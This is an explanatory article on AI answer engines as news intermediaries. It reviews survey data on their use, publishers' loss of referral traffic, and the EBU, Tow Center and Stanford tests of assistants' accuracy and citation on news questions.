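# AI answer engines as news intermediaries and their effect on public knowledge

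## How answer engines came between readers and reporting

An answer engine searches the web and answers a question in writing, either above a list of links or in place of one. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity, and the AI Overviews on Google's search results page. Google began showing AI Overviews to users in the United States in May 2024, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT search that October. People ask these systems about many things, including the news. For about 25 years, people who searched the web for news got links to journalists' reports, but an answer engine shows them its own text first.

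A reader who wants to know why the 2026 war in Iran started can use a search engine or ask an AI assistant, which is an answer engine in the form of a chatbot. An ordinary results page lists headlines from newspapers, broadcasters and reference sites, each with a line or two of text. The reader opens one or two of them and finds a reporter's name, a date, the officials who gave each account, and perhaps a note on what the newspaper could not confirm. If two reports disagree, the reader can see that they do. An AI assistant answers the same question in a few paragraphs, all in the same even tone, with citations (links or source names that support a claim) for some sentences. The reader gets an answer within seconds and can ask a further question, which a results page does not allow, but doesn't see the reports themselves without opening the links.

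### How an answer is made

A language model, the program that writes the text, contains no information about events after its training ended. For news, it therefore depends on retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages before the model writes. OpenAI and Google have both published outlines of the process, and each step can introduce a different kind of error.

The system begins by turning the question into searches. *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a molecule on certain immune cells. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, run a narrower search naming one drug and a conference. Google calls its version query fan-out. A question about a lawn full of weeds may set off simultaneous searches for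 herbicides, weeding without chemicals and prevention. In rewriting the query, the system can end up answering a different question. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT replaced the user's word "latest" with "2025". An engine that added 2025 to the question about Iran would fetch reports on an earlier war, the twelve days of fighting between Israel and Iran in June of that year. The answer would then be wrong even if every later step worked perfectly. ChatGPT may also use a person's approximate location and saved memories when it rewrites a query, so two people who type the same words can set off different searches.

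Next the system fetches pages. Google picks them from its ordinary search index using its ordinary ranking systems. ChatGPT sometimes uses outside search providers, and a site that wants to appear has to allow OpenAI's own crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages. The system may miss the best report because the publisher has blocked the crawler, because the report is behind a paywall, or because it is only an hour old. The system then uses whatever it did find, which could be a week-old account or another site's rewrite of the missing report.

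The system selects the passages relevant to the query from the pages it has. The companies describe this step in the least detail, though Google tells website owners that its systems can identify the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. Passages can lose their context in this step. For example, the model may receive one government's account of how a war began without the sentence that attributes it to that government. A correction at the end of an article may not match any query, so the system may leave it out.

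The language model then writes the answer, using the passages and patterns it learned in training. It can merge two reports into a claim that appears in neither, present an allegation as fact, or fill a gap with something plausible. A statement that the cited pages do not support is called an unsupported claim. Checking citations is different from checking facts, because an unsupported claim can still be true and a supported one can repeat an error from the cited page.

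The last step is citation, and the cited pages are not necessarily the ones the text came from. Google explained in *AI features and your website*, a guide that was online in May 2026, that its models find more supporting pages while they generate a response, so that it can show a wider set of links. A link beside a sentence may therefore lead to a page that the system matched to the sentence rather than the page the sentence was based on. The system can match the wrong page, or cite a copy of a story and leave out the newspaper that broke it. OpenAI warns users that citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises them to open the source and check whether it supports the answer. This helps with errors in writing and citation, but less with errors in rewriting and retrieval, because a reader who opens every link will still not find a report that the system failed to fetch.

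### Answers people choose and answers they meet

People choose to open an AI assistant, but an AI Overview can appear in an ordinary Google search without the user asking for one. Google shows one only when its systems determine that it adds something to the ordinary results, and the company says that often none appears. It is more cautious still with news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) compared British searches about the Iran war and found no AI Overview on queries about the latest events, where Google showed a row of press reports labelled Top Stories. Broader searches about the background to the war, which probably include questions about why it started, did bring up AI summaries.

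Google also runs AI Mode, a conversational search page where an AI answer replaces the list of results. In July 2026, Google's chief executive told investors that the company had joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). This makes it harder to distinguish the summaries that appear automatically from the conversations users choose to start.

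AI answers that appear without being requested have the larger audience. Fortune (2026) reported in May that, according to Google, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion users, and AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users by July. The Gemini app had 900 million monthly users in May and had reached 1 billion by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). In early November, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion users to 1.2 billion in two months. Fry also put ChatGPT's search-like queries at roughly a fifth of Google's volume, although the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* noted that OpenAI did not explain how it made the comparison. The companies count people who use these products for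 any purpose, and many people must appear in several of the totals, so the figures indicate how widely the products are used but not how much news people get from them.

### Who asks chatbots for news

The Digital News Report, a yearly survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, provides a better measure for news. The 2026 edition surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. It found that 10% of people use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source of news. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

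Use of standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini for news grew unevenly. In the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), it doubled within the year in Greece, to 12%, and in South Korea, to 14%, but did not increase in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Britain had the lowest use of any market, at 4%. These percentages leave out people who read an AI Overview about a news story during an ordinary search, and that group could well be larger.

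People who use chatbots for news generally still follow it through other sources. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of them as "news lovers", who follow the news often and with strong interest, compared with 22% of the whole sample. These users also visit more outlets than average and use more kinds of platform. For now, most of them can compare what a chatbot tells them with what they have read elsewhere. The survey doesn't show whether this will hold as use spreads to people who follow the news less closely.

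Among people who use chatbots for news, the most common use is asking follow-up questions, reported by 42%. About a third use a chatbot to get the latest news (35%), summarise it (34%) or judge how reliable a news source is (33%), and 30% use it to make the news easier to understand. When asked for their reasons, 42% said they wanted more depth or explanation, 39% found it faster than other ways of getting news, 35% used it to bring together stories from several outlets and 33% used it to translate news into their own language. The press has seldom been able to offer some of these benefits. Readers cannot ask a newspaper article for a simpler explanation, and few outlets publish in more than one or two languages. In Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is not free, checking news sources ranks high among the uses.

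People who use AI chatbots for news trust them more than people who do not. Across all markets, 20% of people trust the news they get from chatbots, against 37% who trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among those who use chatbots for news and 17% among those who do not. Since nine in ten people do not use them for news, the overall 20% mostly reflects the opinion of nonusers. The Reuters Institute also found that countries with more trust in chatbots have more use, and that this link is stronger than it is for social media, perhaps because people run into news on social media by accident but have to choose to ask a chatbot. Trust may lead people to use chatbots, or use may build trust; a survey taken at one moment cannot show which. The 44% also does not measure how reliable the answers are, because people who do not check them cannot tell a fluent wrong answer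 from a fluent right one.

In an earlier six-country survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), many respondents said they treat AI answers in search as a first pass and verify them elsewhere, especially on health and politics. In the 2026 survey, 42% of those who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, compared with 44% for search engines and 36% for social media. The Reuters Institute cautions that people's accounts of their own clicking may differ from what they do. People who click from a chatbot are less likely than those who click from search to want more detail, and more likely to want to verify the story or find out about its source, seemingly because the chatbot has already given them the story.

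### Content in return for visits

That change in the reason for a click matters to publishers, the organisations that put reporting and other content on the web, because clicks were what they got in return for letting search engines copy their pages. The search engine showed a headline and a short extract, and sold advertising beside the results. Readers who wanted the story clicked, and the publisher earned advertising and subscription income from these visits, known as referral traffic. Usually neither side paid the other, and no contract bound them. A publisher could block a search engine's crawler with a line in a file on its site, but few did because their sites would almost disappear from search results. Even before AI, search engines had long shown the weather, football scores and dictionary definitions on the results page itself, so some searches ended without a click on any link.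 These are known as zero-click searches. News reports were mostly unaffected, since a headline and an extract seldom told the whole story.

An answer engine can tell readers enough of a news story that they no longer need to visit the publisher that supplied it. Publishers fear an outcome they call "Google Zero", in which search sends them almost no readers.

The companies dispute this picture. In *Introducing ChatGPT search*, OpenAI promised content owners "new opportunities to reach a broader audience" and quoted the head of Le Monde, an OpenAI partner, who welcomed the arrangement as a way to test innovations early. Pichai says that Google's AI features lead people to search more and now send billions of clicks to websites every week. Google adds that people who click from a results page with an AI Overview tend to stay longer on the site. All of this can be true while publishers lose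 readers, because the number of visits is the number of searches multiplied by the share that end in a click. If AI raised searches by 10% and cut that share by 30%, visits would fall by 23%, and there might still be billions of clicks. The share can't be calculated from Google's total alone, but an experiment that removed AI summaries from Google Search found that people click less when the summaries are there.

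Google has begun to test an opt-out that lets publishers withhold their pages from AI answers. A site that uses it gets no traffic from the AI features, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, but keeps its place in the ordinary results.

### What a society knows

A lost visit is a commercial matter for one publisher, but it might also concern people who never read that publisher. Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things from and with one another, helps explain why. Its central idea is knowledge by testimony, which means learning something because somebody else told you. Almost everything a person knows about a distant war comes from testimony, usually through several people. For example, a witness told a reporter, an editor checked the reporter's work, and a reader trusted the newspaper.

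Philosophers disagree about what entitles a reader to believe a report. David Hume held in 1748 that trust in a witness must rest on experience of how often such witnesses are right. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. Answer engines cause problems on either view. A reader who follows Hume needs to know whose record to consult, and cannot tell from a paragraph that blends five sources. A reader who follows Reid depends on signs that would give cause for doubt, such as an old date, an outlet with a bad name or the label "satire", and these are lost when a system extracts a passage and rewrites it. Richard Moran set out a third view in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), that speakers give others a reason to believe them by taking responsibility for the truth of what they say. A newspaper does this when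 it prints a story under its name. It is hard to say who takes that responsibility for a generated paragraph unless the reader can trace it back to the newspaper.

In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), Alvin Goldman proposed judging institutions such as the press, the courts and science by how well they lead people to true beliefs. Collective epistemics, in that spirit, means how well a society as a whole finds out, shares, checks and corrects what it takes to be true. It can get worse even when every reader is better served. Quick, accurate summaries of the morning's reporting help each person who reads them, but if they also take away the income that paid for the reporting, there will be less reporting to summarise next year.

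Five questions about answer engines follow from the definition.

1. Are the answers right? European broadcasters found a significant fault in 45% of the news answers they tested. A false sentence is only one way to mislead, since a set of true sentences can do it by leaving something out.
2. Can a reader trace the claims? Without a path back to the report, a reader has no means of telling a right answer from a wrong one, and no way to learn who stands behind it.
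3. Are the sources varied and independent? Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds, and that an outlet is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report lifts the probability to 80%. A second outlet that found out the same thing for itself lifts it to 94%. A second outlet that copied the first adds nothing, yet in a list of citations the two cases look alike.
4. Does anyone still do the original reporting, the journalism that establishes facts not yet public? An answer engine can rearrange what reporters have published, but it does not sit through the council meeting or talk to the witness, and visits have helped to pay the people who do.
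5. Does anyone correct the errors? A newspaper's mistake stands in front of all its readers, and one who knows better can write in. An answer engine composes a new reply for each user, so the same mistake can reach thousands of people in different wordings without any of them seeing that it is widespread. In its favour, a system that fetches pages afresh can pick up a correction within hours, where a printed error stays in print. That helps the next person who asks, and does nothing for those who already have the wrong answer.

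## The European broadcasters' test of news answers

The 45% figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published in October 2025. The BBC led the study and the EBU coordinated it. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Journalists often quote the figure, sometimes to support claims that go beyond what the study measured.

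### How the test worked

The project team wrote 30 questions based on real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, translating them where necessary. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Some broadcasters added their own questions about national stories. Many broadcasters normally block the AI companies' crawlers but lifted the blocks for the test.

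A total of 271 journalists rated more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. The main percentages come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. The journalists used five criteria. For accuracy, they rated the facts and the wording of direct quotations separately. For sourcing, they judged whether the cited pages supported the claims. The other three criteria were whether an answer kept opinion apart from fact, whether it attributed judgements to the broadcaster that its reports did not contain, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context.

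Journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. An answer with no link to a specific page counted as having a significant sourcing issue, even if everything in it was true.

### What the journalists found

Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some size. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and 14% lacked important context. Some answers had more than one of these problems. Among the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it because the assistant had invented it, altered it or attributed it to the wrong speaker.

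The four assistants differed widely in the share of their answers that had a significant issue, as the table shows. The last two columns come from the EBU's raw counts.

| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Context | Facts, leaving out quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 16% |

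Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue, mainly because of poor sourcing, but the fewest with a significant factual error. Of its answers, 42% had no link to a specific page, and 54% credited a source in the text while linking to something else or to nothing. Gemini produced 57% of all the serious sourcing problems in the study, and without it, the overall share of answers with a significant issue would fall from 45% to about 34%. It also misquoted more than the others. Counting misquotations as well as factual errors, all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

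The subject of the question also made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found a significant issue in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war and 47% for how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Assistants had the most difficulty where the facts had changed quickly, many actors were involved, or it mattered who had made a claim, as is the case in much of the news.

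### Three answers

On 30 May 2025, when Leo XIV was already pope, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the Pope was. Copilot answered that the current pope was Francis and, in the same reply, that Francis had died on 21 April. It cited the Dutch Wikipedia page about him. Copilot had retrieved the fact it needed, so the error arose when it wrote the answer, probably because the model had learned from many older texts in which Francis was pope. ChatGPT made the same mistake when the Finnish broadcaster Yle tested it in Swedish, and for one of its claims it cited Wikipedia's unrelated article about Yle.

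ChatGPT's error in an answer for VRT, the Flemish broadcaster, is much harder to notice. Asked whether climate change was getting better, it wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers appear in the source, and only the word "analysed" is wrong. The researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of the answer would conclude that climate change had worsened about 11% of the disasters studied, when the actual share was 86%.

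The third answer came from Gemini, which the Canadian broadcaster CBC had asked how the recent fires in Los Angeles started. The answer may well have been right about the fires, but it credited CBC News several times, including for the view that human-caused climate change had created the critical conditions. None of its five links led to CBC; they went to NPR, PBS, Encyclopaedia Britannica and two specialist sites. CBC's journalists could find such statements only in interviews with experts. On Moran's view of testimony, the answer gave readers a reason for belief that did not exist, because CBC had never taken responsibility for the claim.

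The assistants seldom declined to answer when they lacked a good answer, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions. When Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, and suggested that the user might be confusing the event with a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. This question was among those that caused the fewest problems overall.

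Readers are unlikely to catch such errors. The journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. Yet in a separate BBC survey, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. In the same research, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors, so AI errors can reduce trust in newspapers and broadcasters that did not make them.

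### What had improved since the BBC's first test

The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024. BBC journalists rated the answers to 100 news questions and found significant issues in 51% of them and at least some issue in nine in ten (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*). Gemini, for example, answered that the National Health Service advises smokers to quit by means other than vaping, when the service recommends vaping to smokers who want to stop. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors (The Hill, *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries*).

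The international results can't be compared with these, but the BBC's own share of the second round can. The EBU reported that the proportion of answers in that share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Gemini's accuracy improved most, with significant accuracy problems falling from 46% of its answers to 25%. Copilot also became more accurate, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. Gemini's rate of significant sourcing problems stayed at about 47%, while the other three assistants' rates fell to between 10% and 15%. Copilot's fell most, from 27% to 10%. All four became better at separating opinion from fact, and significant problems of that kind fell from 12% of answers to 3%.

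The samples were small, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. A fall of 14 points is too large to put down to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems across the four assistants, from 31% to 25%, could be chance. The questions also differed between rounds, and the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round but free ones in the second. If paid versions make fewer mistakes, the real improvement was larger than the measured one, though a test published in March 2025 gives some reason to doubt that paid versions are more accurate.

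### Finding the article behind a quotation

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested only how well AI search tools cite news articles, not whether their answers about the news are true. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar randomly chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and picked an excerpt from each article. They gave the excerpts to eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for 1,600 queries in all. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

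Together the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. Gemini gave one completely correct answer in 200. Many links were also broken, and 154 of the 200 citations from Grok 3 led to error pages.

Most of the wrong answers came without any warning. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and it never declined to answer. Copilot was the exception, declining more queries than it answered. The two paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave both more right answers and more wrong ones than their free equivalents because they were less likely to decline. A tool that answers less often may be better for readers who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

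Some of the publishers had licensing deals that gave an AI company direct access to their articles, but this did not guarantee correct citations. Time, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. But ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI, and it didn't provide a link. The Texas Tribune was a Perplexity partner, yet Perplexity Pro cited copies on other sites for three of the Tribune's ten articles, which gives the visits and the credit to the sites that republished them.

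Blocking the crawlers did not reliably keep articles out of the answers. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles that its crawler was not supposed to read. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, which had blocked its crawler and put the articles behind a paywall. The tools may have found the text quoted or republished elsewhere, so this does not prove that Perplexity ignored the blocks. For example, USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of a USA Today article on Yahoo News.

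The test is a weak comparison with ordinary search because Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. Matching an exact string of words also suits a search engine, and few people use a chatbot for it. They ran each query only once, although answers vary between attempts. The test is much better evidence that the tools guessed when they had not found the article, since "I couldn't find it" was always an acceptable answer.

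### How much the figures can bear

The journalists who rated the news answers in the EBU study worked for public broadcasters, which had an interest in the outcome because they compete with AI assistants for attention. The EBU also used the findings to press regulators to enforce existing laws against the AI companies. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one company, but not from judging all four harshly. Some of their complaints were exacting. Spain's RTVE faulted ChatGPT for writing that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience" when the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The Dutch NOS objected to the phrase "positive steps" in an answer about climate change.

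Some newsrooms may also have rated answers more strictly than others. The share of answers with a significant issue was 26% at one broadcaster and 67% at another, and the EBU warns that differences in rating probably explain part of this gap. It doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. However, teams at each broadcaster checked that there was clear evidence for every significant issue, which should have removed some of the exaggerated ones. Some faults also need no judgement to identify, such as a missing link or a claim that Pope Francis was still alive after his death.

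Broadcasters also chose the questions, and their choices probably helped the assistants. The project team picked the popular searches that the most broadcasters had covered, without considering difficulty. It had to settle the list well before the test, so few of the stories were still developing when the assistants answered. Lifting the crawler blocks gave the assistants more reporting to work from than they usually have. Asking them to use a particular broadcaster's sources probably hurt their results. Most users would never make that request, and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its reports. Gemini might have done better than 72% on sourcing without the request.

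The phrase "significant issue" causes the most confusion because it covers far more than falsehood. The EBU found a significant issue in 45% of answers, but a significant factual error in about 17%, or 20% with misquotations included. The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), nevertheless applied the word "misrepresent" to the whole 45%. Gizmodo's *AI Assistants Get News Wrong 45% of the Time, Study Finds* went further and called all of those answers wrong. One answer in five could materially mislead readers, which is a poor record for a news source but less than half the rate the headlines suggest.

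The journalists also did not score any news summaries written by people under the same rules, so the study can't show whether 20% is worse than what readers would get elsewhere. Press accounts of such tests contain errors too. Gizmodo reported that 30% of answers had major accuracy problems, rather than 20%. Digital Content Next (2025), a trade body for online publishers, listed Claude, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews among the tools in the Tow Center's test, which included none of them. Two errors are too few to estimate how often press accounts are wrong. The EBU accepts that all media organisations sometimes make errors of these types, but argues that they have procedures to find, admit and correct them, which AI assistants lack.

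NPR, the American public radio network and one of the 22 participants, later ran a test that did compare chatbots with search engines. With NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, it put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Questions with a falsehood built into them are a special case, so this does not overturn the broadcasters' findings, but it does mean that an assistant with many faults can still serve a reader better than a page of links.

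### The companies' replies and the models since

The companies have said little about the details of the EBU study. Reuters asked them for comment, but its story in the Deccan Herald reported only their earlier positions. Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working to reduce hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements generated by a model. Perplexity's website listed an accuracy of 93.9% for one of its "Deep Research" modes, but the broadcasters tested a different product, its free default.

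The Tow Center contacted every company in its test. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the specific findings. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, OpenAI said that it helped 400 million weekly users discover good content through summaries, quotations and clear links, and that it had worked with partners to improve citations. Microsoft said that it respected publishers' instructions to crawlers. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, gave the most hopeful response. He usually answers such complaints by saying, "Today is the worst that the product will ever be."

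In the EBU study, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity offered free users no choice of model. By mid-October 2025, a few days before the study came out, OpenAI had moved free users to GPT-5, and newer models have since replaced these. The EBU also considered testing Google's AI Overviews but left them out because Google often showed none for the study's questions.

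The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, which is difficult because rating the answers takes hundreds of journalists. It does not seem to have published another round by July 2026. That month, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in reporting an EBU appeal at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun its own benchmark, and *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports from it. A 2026 test at Stanford provides newer figures for accuracy on the day a story breaks, which the broadcasters' list of questions could hardly measure.

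## The Stanford test on same-day news

People often ask about a story within hours of the first report, when an answer engine can find few pages about it and readers have little to check the answer against. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested assistants on news this recent and reported the results in *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*. The strongest assistants answered about 95% of the questions correctly, which at first seems to conflict with the European broadcasters' finding of a significant issue in 45% of answers.

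### Questions a few hours old

Every day from 9 to 22 February, the researchers' software collected the top articles from six of the BBC's regional services: the English service for the United States and Canada, the French service for Africa, and the Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions, with five options each, from each service's articles. The questions were about details that tend to appear only in the article, such as an exact figure, a date or an official's name. One was about when a Lamborghini had crashed on VIP Road in the Indian city of Kanpur, and where on the road.

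At about 3 p.m. local time each day, the researchers put that day's questions to six AI assistants with web search switched on. The assistants were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini, xAI's Grok 4, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Over the two weeks, the researchers asked 2,100 questions and collected 12,600 answers. They used the interfaces that the companies sell to software developers, so the apps that most people use may answer somewhat differently.

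### Right answers, with and without options

Four of the six assistants answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test of current events, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The comparison is rough because RealTimeQA took its questions from weekly news quizzes in English, but the improvement is large.

Multiple choice makes the assistants look more accurate than they are, however, because the options show them what kind of answer to look for and let them rule some out. When the researchers switched off web search, four of the leading assistants still got between 51% and 61% of the North American questions right, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing. To see how much the options helped, the researchers asked the 6 April questions both with and without them. Three language models separately graded the answers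 given without options, and the last column of the table gives a range where they disagreed.

| Assistant | Multiple choice, 14 days | Multiple choice, 6 April | Free answers, 6 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 93% | 78–79% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 97% | 82–86% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 93% | 75–77% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 81% | 65–66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 69% | 45–47% |

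On average, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points, from 87% to about 70%. The assistants' ranking hardly changed, although Gemini 3 Pro's April figures cover only four of the six services. Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked first over the 14 days, had also written the questions. The researchers estimate that this raised the top assistants' scores by about one point at most, which is more than Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Grok 4.

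People don't give a chatbot five options when they ask about the news, so the free-response results are a better guide to what a reader would get. Suzgun and colleagues expect accuracy to be even lower in real use, because their questions gave the date and were precisely worded. But their questions were also harder than most that readers ask. One, from the French service, asked for the size of a land grant in Florida in 1813. Few readers need to know that, and an assistant that misses such a detail may still get the main facts of the story right.

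### Where the wrong answers came from

The six assistants gave 1,497 wrong answers over the two weeks. Three language models sorted them into eight types by majority vote. In 38.8% of the errors, the assistant found no adequate page. In another 32.7%, it found a page on the same subject that gave different details, and answered from that. Only 3% came from misreading the right page. About 9% were failures of form. For example, GPT-5 explained that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, which was option D, but then answered A.

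The researchers conclude that retrieval limits these systems more than reasoning does. The percentages make the two look easier to separate than they are, because the language model writes the search queries and chooses among the results. A bad query counts as a retrieval failure, though a better model might not have written it. The three judges were also unanimous on only about 55% of the errors.

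The second type of error is more interesting for public knowledge. A question about Indian seafarers shows how it happens. On 9 February, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian. The test question asked for this percentage in Hindi, without mentioning the BBC. GPT-5 did not retrieve the BBC article. It found an English-language shipping industry site that gave the more widely cited figure of 10% to 12%, and answered in one Hindi sentence that the share was about 10%, with a link to the site.

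The researchers scored this as an error because it did not match the article, but GPT-5 had read its source correctly and cited it, and the scoring doesn't settle which figure is true. The researchers call such answers "smart wrong", meaning that they fit the evidence the assistant consulted but not the report behind the question. A reader who opened both sources would have seen that they disagreed by several points, and might have noticed that they counted different groups of workers, but GPT-5's reply gave one number and no sign that another existed.

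In some other cases the assistant's answer was arguably more careful than the BBC's. The BBC wrote that the TV series *Dawson's Creek* had averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 averaged Wikipedia's figures for each season, got 4.95 million and chose five million, which counted as wrong. The BBC gave 125 million as the audience for Bad Bunny's Super Bowl half-time show. Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million, but mentioned that 125 million was the average for the whole game and that one estimate for the show itself was 128.2 million, which was not among the options. Some of the 1,497 errors are disagreements between sources, so the rate of false answers was probably a little lower than the error rate.

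Other answers were wrong. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, the BBC reported that a local councillor, Chris Norbury, had waited until after 17:00 to learn that his wife was safe. Gemini 3 Pro could not find that time. Instead, it added the "more than two hours" that people had spent locked inside the school to the start of the shooting, 13:20, and gave 15:30 as fact.

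### The Hindi gap

All six assistants did worst in Hindi. They averaged 79.3% there, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% on the other five services. The gap was smaller for the best assistants. Gemini 3 Flash still got 90% of the Hindi questions right, but GPT-5 got only 75%. Even without GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the six, about 16% of the Hindi answers were wrong, compared with 5% to 8% on the other services.

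Suzgun and colleagues trace the lower accuracy in Hindi to search. Web search raised accuracy by 31 to 46 points on the North American questions, but it raised GPT-5's accuracy by only 15 points on the Hindi questions, which suggests that search often failed to return the pages the model needed. A general weakness outside English can't explain the gap, because accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within about two and a half points of English. The assistants also read and write Hindi fluently.

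When the assistants do not find the Hindi article, they often find an English page on the same subject. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia most, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. It received only 3.1% of the citations, so its lead was narrow and the rest were spread over many sites. But across the whole study, nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English, although five of the six BBC services publish in other languages. The tenth was Anadolu, the Turkish news agency.

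A Hindi speaker who asks about a village accident or a state examination may therefore get a foreign summary instead of the local report. Checking with a second assistant might not help, because assistants from all four companies tended to make similar wrong substitutions. Two assistants that agree would seem to be separate sources, even though both may have used the same English page.

Two things may exaggerate the gap. BBC Hindi carries more stories on local affairs, transport and education, on which the assistants did worse in every language. Comparing stories on the same topic narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust their results to the user's location. A user in Delhi might get more Hindi pages, but the researchers didn't test this.

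An answer can also be wrong when it cites a page in the user's own language. When NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, it cited the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed.

### Which assistants cite the BBC

Every question in the Stanford test came from a BBC article, but most of the assistants rarely cited the BBC. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9%, Gemini 3 Pro in 4.1% and GPT-5 in 0.2%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never did. The Gemini figures may be too low, because Gemini's links pass through a Google redirect that the researchers could not follow automatically.

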